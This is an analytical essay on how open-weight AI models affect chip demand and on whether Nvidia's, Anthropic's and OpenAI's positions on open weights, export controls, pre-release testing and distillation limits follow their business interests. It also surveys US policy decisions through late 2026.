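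Much of the use of open models happens outside OpenRouter. Companies run them on their own machines, buy access directly from hosts or build them into products. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor acknowledged in March that its Composer 2 agent ran on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. A survey that asked programmers which models they use could easily miss this. Most customers of closed labs don't go through OpenRouter either, so its figures could overstate or understate open models' share of the whole market.

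Kress also cited OpenRouter when she spoke to investors, saying that its weekly traffic was 35 times that of a year earlier and 3.5 times that of three months earlier. Those figures cover open and closed models together. Nvidia breaks down its data-centre sales by type of customer, not by the type of model the customer runs.

### Whether users save money or use more

Some companies adopt open models to cut their bills. InternetUA reports that the delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for less demanding ones. *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (Constantin, 2026) compares a price of $50 for a million tokens from Anthropic with 87 cents from DeepSeek. At those prices, a company that moved all its work from Anthropic to DeepSeek would have to use about 57 times as many tokens to spend the same amount.

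For most of 2026, total spending by OpenRouter's customers rose as prices fell. Between early January and late November, the average price of a token fell by 84 per cent, paid use grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold. But the average price fell partly because customers chose cheaper models, and spending would probably have risen even at the old prices because of new customers and more capable agents.

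The pattern changed in the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid use rose 39 per cent in the latest four-week comparison while spending hardly changed, so the average price must have fallen by about 28 per cent. A measure of price elasticity based on the same traffic fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. OpenRouter suggests that businesses may have started to control their AI costs more carefully.

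Chip makers can still gain when customers' total spending is flat, as long as closed labs don't cut their training too much. OpenAI's revenue also stopped growing around this time, which fits the theory that customers are moving their spending from closed labs to cheap models. But two months of figures are too few to rely on, and OpenRouter's customers are only a tiny part of OpenAI's market.

### Why old chips cost more to rent

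Rents for older chips rose, which suggests that open models did not reduce total demand for computing. If they had, those rents should have fallen first, because customers with a choice prefer newer chips. Kress told investors in November that some customers were paying up to twice the original price to renew leases on Hopper chips, a generation that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Rents for Nvidia's much newer B300 had risen by over 60 per cent since its launch.

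Token prices had meanwhile fallen by almost 60 per cent since May. Kress said cheaper tokens had led people to use so many more of them that demand for chips grew. A host's cost per token is the hourly rent of a chip divided by the number of tokens it produces per hour. If the rent rises by 60 per cent and the price of a token falls by 60 per cent, a host needs each chip to produce 1.6/0.4 = 4 times as many tokens to keep the same percentage markup. Better software and smaller models can provide some of that increase. Customers who switch to cheaper models also lower the average price, even if no individual model gets cheaper.

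The higher rents are good evidence against the fear that efficient models would soon leave chips idle. They're weaker evidence for Kress's explanation, because closed labs rent chips too, and shortages of memory or electricity can raise rents by delaying new data centres. Kress was also speaking for a company that wants investors to expect strong demand, and "up to twice" describes only the most expensive renewals.

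Daily GPU rental prices around a major release would be more informative. If K3 created much new demand, rents for the large linked systems it needs should have risen in August relative to rents for small, unconnected GPUs that cannot run it. A similar rise before its weights were released on 27 July, or after the launch of a large closed model, would suggest another cause.

### Open models on other companies' chips

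Nvidia gains nothing directly from an open model that runs on a competitor's hardware. The most important case is DeepSeek, which in April 2026 released V4, a model that can run on Huawei's processors as well as Nvidia's, according to Fortune. A month earlier, *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article about Nemotron 3 Super, mentioned reports that DeepSeek had trained an upcoming model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. If the reports are right, Nvidia lost the work of training that model and part of the work of running it.

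The article adds that Chinese developers increasingly adapt their open models to chips other than Nvidia's, which could lead developers elsewhere to switch. V4 runs on Ascend, but that does not show how often people use Ascend to run it. Most hosts outside China rent out Nvidia chips, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on those instead.

Other leading models appear to rely more on Nvidia chips. In the dispute over whether Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips, neither side suggested that it had trained K3 on Huawei chips. Hugging Face reportedly ran Nvidia's own version of GLM-5.2. Google's Gemma and Huawei's Pangu run on their makers' own chips, but neither is among the strongest open models.

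Nvidia currently loses little from the use of Huawei's chips in China, because it sells few advanced chips there anyway. It would lose more if customers elsewhere began running Chinese models on Huawei's Ascend chips, or on chips from AMD, Google or Amazon. But it may gain business when a customer switches from Anthropic, which relies partly on Amazon's and Google's chips, to K3 on a rented Nvidia system.

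### The missing data

Let *A* be the amount that people spend on chips to train and run open models, and *B* the amount that closed labs would have spent on chips but did not because of open models. Chip makers as a whole gain if *A* is larger than *B*. If Nvidia supplies a share *a* of the first amount and would have supplied a share *b* of the second, its revenue changes by

*aA* − *bB*.

Suppose *A* is $10 billion, *B* is $8 billion and *b* is one half. Nvidia then gains if it supplies more than 40 per cent of the chips for open models. The real values are not public, but several companies could help to estimate them:

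| Data | Who has it | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip hours for each model, by type of chip | Cloud companies and hosts | *A* and *a* |
| The same customers' bills and use before and after they adopt an open model | Large customers, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter | Whether customers save money or use more |
| Chip orders and training budgets before and after major open releases | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | *B* and *b* |
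| Use of DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips | Huawei, DeepSeek and Chinese cloud companies | *a* |

Nvidia knows which companies buy its chips, but not always which models run on them. A cloud company that rents out the chips may not know this either, and may have promised its customers not to look. Nvidia missed the 4 December deadline for its detailed report on the October quarter and expects to file it within days. Unless it changes how it breaks down its sales, the report will not separate sales for open models from sales for closed ones.

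*B* is the hardest to estimate, because even OpenAI cannot know exactly how many chips it would have ordered if K3 had never existed. Economists might be able to estimate it if Congress barred federal contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, as two Republican committee chairs want. They could then compare the contractors' spending on computing with that of similar companies still free to use the models. If the contractors went back to closed models, their payments to closed labs would also indicate how much income those labs had been losing to open models.

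## Do positions on open weights follow business interests?

Even complete sales data would show only how open models affected demand for chips, not why a company supported them. Another way to look for motives is to compare what companies say with what they sell. Axios suggested in July that income helps predict a company's position. That prediction works well for chip makers but badly for companies that sell closed models.

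### Who signed the July letter

Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and groups signed the letter on 24 July. Huang promoted it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). By 28 July more than 50 companies had backed it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). A later copy that Microsoft hosts has 273 signatories. Sorted by their main business, they divide roughly as follows:

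| Business | First 25 | Later 273 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells chips, servers or rented computing | 5 | about 36 | Nvidia, Dell, CoreWeave |
| Develops leading closed models | 1 | 4 | Meta, Google, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Neither | 19 | about 234 | Mozilla, DoorDash, Y Combinator |

Google belongs in both of the first two rows. The counts are approximate because some software companies also rent out a little computing power. A looser definition would add about ten names to the first group.

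Chip makers mostly acted in line with their financial interests. AMD, Intel, Groq and SambaNova also signed. They compete with Nvidia, but open models can help them find customers too.

But companies that sell hardware or computing make up only a fifth of the first list and about an eighth of the later one. Many of the others save money when models are cheap. DoorDash, for example, told congressional investigators that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and paid their developers nothing, as IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Venture capital firms own shares in start-ups that would pay closed labs if they couldn't use open models.

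Business interest can therefore explain nearly every signature, whether from a chip maker, a delivery company or an investment fund. This makes it a weak theory, because hardly any signature could count against it. A better test would include companies that refused to sign, but the list names only those that agreed. Oracle, which rents out computing, and Cerebras, which mainly serves open models on its own chips, are missing. They may have disagreed with the letter, or nobody may have asked them.

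### Why OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI is the clearest case against the theory that positions follow business interests. It earns its money from closed models, and on 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two labs shared a position. OpenAI signed the letter within days, "quietly" according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*.

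Signing required little of it, since the letter asks the government to avoid premature restrictions but does not commit anyone to publishing a model. The signatories also agree that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, which favors closed labs. That passage was already in the first version, and the wording hardly changed afterwards, so OpenAI and Google do not seem to have won concessions by waiting.

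OpenAI could also cite gpt-oss, the open-weight model it had released a year earlier. A company can sign a public letter while asking officials for something else in private. The New York Times had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. A signature is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI wants than its proposals to the government.

Google's income does not clearly predict either choice. Free models compete with Gemini, but Google also rents out computing power that customers can use to run them. Amazon is in a similar position, since it rents out computing power and has invested heavily in Anthropic, and it also signed. SpaceX, which sells access to Grok, signed too. It had said when it joined Nvidia's alliance that it planned to release Grok's weights.

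### Anthropic's interest and its denial

Anthropic is the only leading lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). This fits its financial interests, because some American companies would go back to paying for Claude if Washington barred them from using Kimi K3. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accuses the company of seeking regulatory capture, in which a large company helps write safety rules that smaller competitors cannot meet. He also says Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the American state offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

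Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

The denial is weak evidence by itself, because a company that secretly wanted a ban would also deny wanting one. His opposition to a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models is stronger evidence, since such a ban would probably bring Anthropic customers sooner than any of his own proposals. But he published this after critics had accused Anthropic of protecting its business, when supporting a ban would have damaged its reputation further. He also supports other measures that would slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

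### What interested testimony is worth

A company's interest changes how much its statements should move a listener. Probability theory makes this precise. For any claim, such as that open weights improve security,

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if the claim is true) / P(statement if it is false).

Suppose a listener is 50 per cent confident in the claim. An expert with nothing to gain might endorse it 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent if it is false. The expert's endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it should raise the listener's confidence to 80 per cent. A chip maker might endorse the claim 95 per cent of the time if it is true and 85 per cent if it is false. Its endorsement is only about 1.1 times as likely if the claim is true, so it should raise the listener's confidence to only 53 per cent.

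A company's statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the company's interest. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chip maker would publicly admit that an open model had damaged security 10 per cent of the time when this was true and 1 per cent of the time when it was false. Someone who had thought the damage as likely as not should be 91 per cent confident of it after the admission. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's statement that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" is more informative than its warnings about the dangerous ones.

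Together, the 36 sellers of hardware and computing who signed provide little more evidence than one of them would, because they signed the same text and have similar reasons to like it. If each had reached its view independently, their small ratios would multiply to about 55, which would be strong evidence.

None of this applies to arguments that anyone can check step by step, or to tests that others can repeat. Anthropic's researchers reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. Readers had reason to be suspicious, because Z.ai competes with Anthropic. Ament and colleagues then used the same model to build working attacks on Firefox, and it no longer mattered much who had made the claim first. Anyone with enough chips can also check whether GLM-5.2 analyses attack code that a closed model refuses to read.

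A company's business interests can still affect which tests it runs and which results it publishes. If a test is repeatable, others can check the published result, but they can't see which tests the company skipped or which results it withheld.

### Policies that pull security and sales apart

A company's support for a policy is weak evidence of its motives when the policy would serve both its sales and its stated security aims. Its positions on policies that would cost it money are better evidence. The table compares the two companies' positions on four policies.

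| Policy | Nvidia | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models | Against, which suits its sales | Against, which does not suit its sales |
| Strict limits on chips for China | Wants the world to build on American chips, which suits its sales | For, which suits its sales |
| Mandatory testing before release | For evaluation, but has not asked for a mandate | For, at some cost to itself and probably more to open developers |
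| Limits on distillation | For narrow limits, which suit its sales | For strong limits, which suit its sales |

Anthropic takes one position that clearly conflicts with its short-term sales, while Nvidia takes none, which is a small point in Anthropic's favour. In an earlier statement on American AI leadership, Amodei also defended the company's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. That refusal reduces Anthropic's revenue, but it also keeps its best models away from potential rivals.

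### Chip export controls

Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling. He argues that China cannot make enough chips to build models stronger than America's. Controls would therefore reduce the danger he fears most, an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI. They would also hinder the training of powerful models that American law cannot reach, including open ones.

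Anthropic's position on such controls fits its business interests as well as security. The controls would leave its Chinese competitors with weaker models, and during a shortage American customers could buy the chips that those competitors could not.

Huang told the Senate that America benefits when the world builds on American technology. That argument also fits Nvidia's interest in revenue, but there is a security case for it. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to help Huawei improve its chips, and the United States then loses influence over both companies.

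The disagreement depends largely on how many good chips Huawei can make. Controls would cost Nvidia sales and achieve little if Huawei could soon supply everything Chinese developers need, but otherwise they will slow those developers down. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model entirely on Huawei's chips, but that doesn't show Huawei can make enough chips for every lab. Controls can also encourage developers to design models that need less computing.

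Outside experts mostly see export controls as useful but limited. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that these controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible chokepoint because a company needs thousands of them to train a large model, whereas anyone can copy the weights once they are published. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, focuses on what Chinese systems can do rather than how far they trail American ones. It warns that open release, compression and low prices spread these systems abroad and create dependence on China (CNAS, 2026).

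In November the Commerce Department tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule to stop this.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since 19 November suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre that offers "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to export them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though qualifying American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter reports the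 sale.

Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, who was no longer Nvidia's chief executive when the rule came out. The Information had linked his connections to more than $7 billion in sales of Nvidia chips to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule and said America's best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

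The rule applies to chips, not weights, so a Chinese company can still publish a model. But with less computing power for training, its next open model may be weaker. Attackers would then have a weaker free model, and so would defenders like those at Hugging Face who rely on Chinese models.

### Mandatory testing before release

Amodei wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. He praises industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, including those from start-ups and universities. He says testing should establish whether open models are more dangerous, and must be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on reducing biological weapons risks because it would also suffer from such weapons.

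This proposal would take Anthropic time and money too, but it can afford the tests and already runs many of them. They could be a much greater burden for an open-weight start-up. So the position is consistent with a concern for security and also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage.

Nvidia recommends rigorous evaluation without asking the government to require it. In the letter, Nvidia and the other signatories call for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". A test could demonstrate a harm before release, but if "demonstrated" means that somebody has already suffered the harm, the protection comes too late for open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them once they are released.

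Sacks and other critics say such scrutiny could stop competitors from releasing models. In its most serious form, the objection is that a mandatory test would amount to a ban on open weights even if it treated every developer alike. Suppose people would do an expected amount of harm *X* with a model if nothing held them back, and safeguards prevent a share *s* of it. A regulator approves the release if the remaining harm is no more than a limit *T*:

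*X*(1 − *s*) ≤ *T*.

If a closed lab's filters and monitoring prevent 90 per cent of the harm, it can release a model for which *X* is ten times *T*. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so *s* is close to zero and *X* itself can't exceed *T*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with Moolenaar's committee, says people could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

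The test would therefore block the open release of every model with *X* between *T* and 10*T*, but allow a closed lab to sell the same model. As models improve, more of them would fall into that range. This could ban the best open models while still allowing weaker ones.

That does not make the test unfair, because if the safeguards on closed models prevent 90 per cent of the harm, the two releases differ in the way the regulator cares about. The objection is stronger if regulators overestimate how well those safeguards work, or ignore the attacks that defenders could prevent with an open model, which the formula above leaves out.

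A regulator could reduce the problem by counting only marginal risk. If people can already do harm *X*₀ with models that are free to download, the condition for an open model becomes

*X* − *X*₀ ≤ *T*.

An American developer could then publish a model about as dangerous as the best Chinese one. But *X*₀ rises with every release, so the regulator would also need a fixed limit for the worst dangers, such as help with pandemic weapons.

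Enforcement is the other weakness. If Washington tested American open models but Moonshot released its model without a test, attackers would download Moonshot's, and the main effect would be fewer American open models. This supports Amodei's view that testing has to be global, but a national mandate could still harm the models Nvidia prefers without stopping attackers.

Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* takes a position between the two companies. The law firm recommends rules based on capability, risk and controls that governments can enforce, not on openness alone. It also says professionals need open models for sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing.

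### Limits on distillation

Distillation is a normal way to train a smaller or cheaper model. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's closed model without permission. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* describes people sending such a model tens of thousands of queries to imitate its behavior. The House committees say major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers.

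Amodei wants the government to act against large-scale operations of this kind. He says such operations cannot put China ahead of the United States but can bring it to within a few months. The letter's signatories want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying and no sweeping restrictions on the technique, and Amodei says he agrees. The limits of lawful use remain in dispute.

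Anthropic's and Nvidia's positions both fit how they make money. Unauthorised distillation hurts Anthropic, which pays for the original research and then has to compete with the copy. Nvidia can gain if the copy is a cheap model that people run on its chips. Nvidia also relies on other developers' models for some of its training data, so broad limits on distillation could disrupt its work.

The security argument for limits on distillation does not depend on either company's motives. Distillation can shorten the time between a closed model's release and an open model of similar ability, so limits could give defenders more time to fix flaws. However, nobody has measured how much distillation affects this lag.

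Companies can also act without a new law. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic restricted users' ability to alter earlier parts of a conversation and stopped older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It also introduced a detection system with a reported false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says distillers could extract 90 to 99 per cent less reasoning as a result. The company lost some revenue and risked blocking legitimate customers, but it was protecting its most valuable product.

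Anthropic asked other American providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers would otherwise move to less protected services. Sacks suggested that such defences could make government action less urgent. In April, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, had urged Congress to act against China's illicit acquisition of American AI capabilities. He sells neither chips nor models, though his institute has its own political commitments.

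### What Washington has decided

By early December 2026, no federal rule barred private American companies in general from using Chinese open-weight models. The government had instead restricted some of its own purchases, tightened chip exports and introduced voluntary reviews:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What it means for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Order barring DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | Covers tools built on DeepSeek's models |
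| 4 August | Voluntary review of powerful models before release | American open-weight models are exempt |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Audits and controls apply to companies that publish weights and to those that don't |
| 19 November | New rule on chips and rented computing | May limit training in China, but not publication |

The Department of Homeland Security made its July order on DeepSeek public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The department cited data protection and the risk of malware, as Woollacott reported in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026). These concerns apply more to DeepSeek's own service than to weights that an agency has scanned for malware and runs on isolated machines.

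Adding a developer to the Entity List may have less effect than officials hoped. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, yet Hugging Face's security team ran its GLM-5.2 model and CAISI downloaded it for testing. The list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company and does not remove files the company has already published.

Congress has considered broader limits. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop the federal government from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to ban models linked to ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and models substantially derived from them. Neither was law when Zhou described them in mid-October.

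On 20 November, the two House committees compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. They found that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months. This supports the committees' warning about dependence. But both companies run the models in the United States, which the committees acknowledge greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

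The committees also cite breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions, where an attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are better evidence of the danger of releasing a capable model than of using one, because a ban on American companies' use of DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker.

Their first recommendation is to build an American alternative. In September Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Nvidia would probably welcome the bill, since it publishes Nemotron and has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October. The White House had left open-weight AI off its August list of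 15 critical technologies, as Stan noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026), even though its 2025 AI Action Plan supported open-source AI.

### Why the review leaves out open models

The review scheme began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 3 June. It lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. The Commerce Department's CAISI had already agreed to lead such evaluations for Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

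On 4 August officials showed AI companies the framework for these reviews. It covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability, Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media. Developers may disagree with the government about what counts as state of the art. The reviews are voluntary, though some people in the industry think releasing a model without one would be risky.

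The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026). Smaller labs complained about the secrecy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics fear the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

The exemption makes little sense if the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, since a developer can withdraw a closed model but not published weights. It is easier to defend if American open models are too weak to add much danger. Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that officials told companies they might extend the scheme to open models. Xinhua says this could happen if such models became much more capable.

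For now, the scheme suits Nvidia, which can publish Nemotron without a government review. It gives Anthropic a commercial reason, in addition to Amodei's security reasons, to want the same review for open models.

### The September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). These commitments concern how a company manages its own work, so they can apply to Nvidia's open models as well as Anthropic's closed ones. An auditor could check whether Nvidia tested a model for misuse before publishing it, but could not monitor what people do with the weights after downloading them. The accord also does not cover Moonshot or Z.ai, which did not sign it.

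Both Nvidia and Anthropic could sign the accord without giving up the policies they prefer, so their signatures are weak evidence of their motives. The accord could become more demanding. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering giving it legal force, and as of 3 December the six companies were to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for their internal controls due by 31 January 2027.
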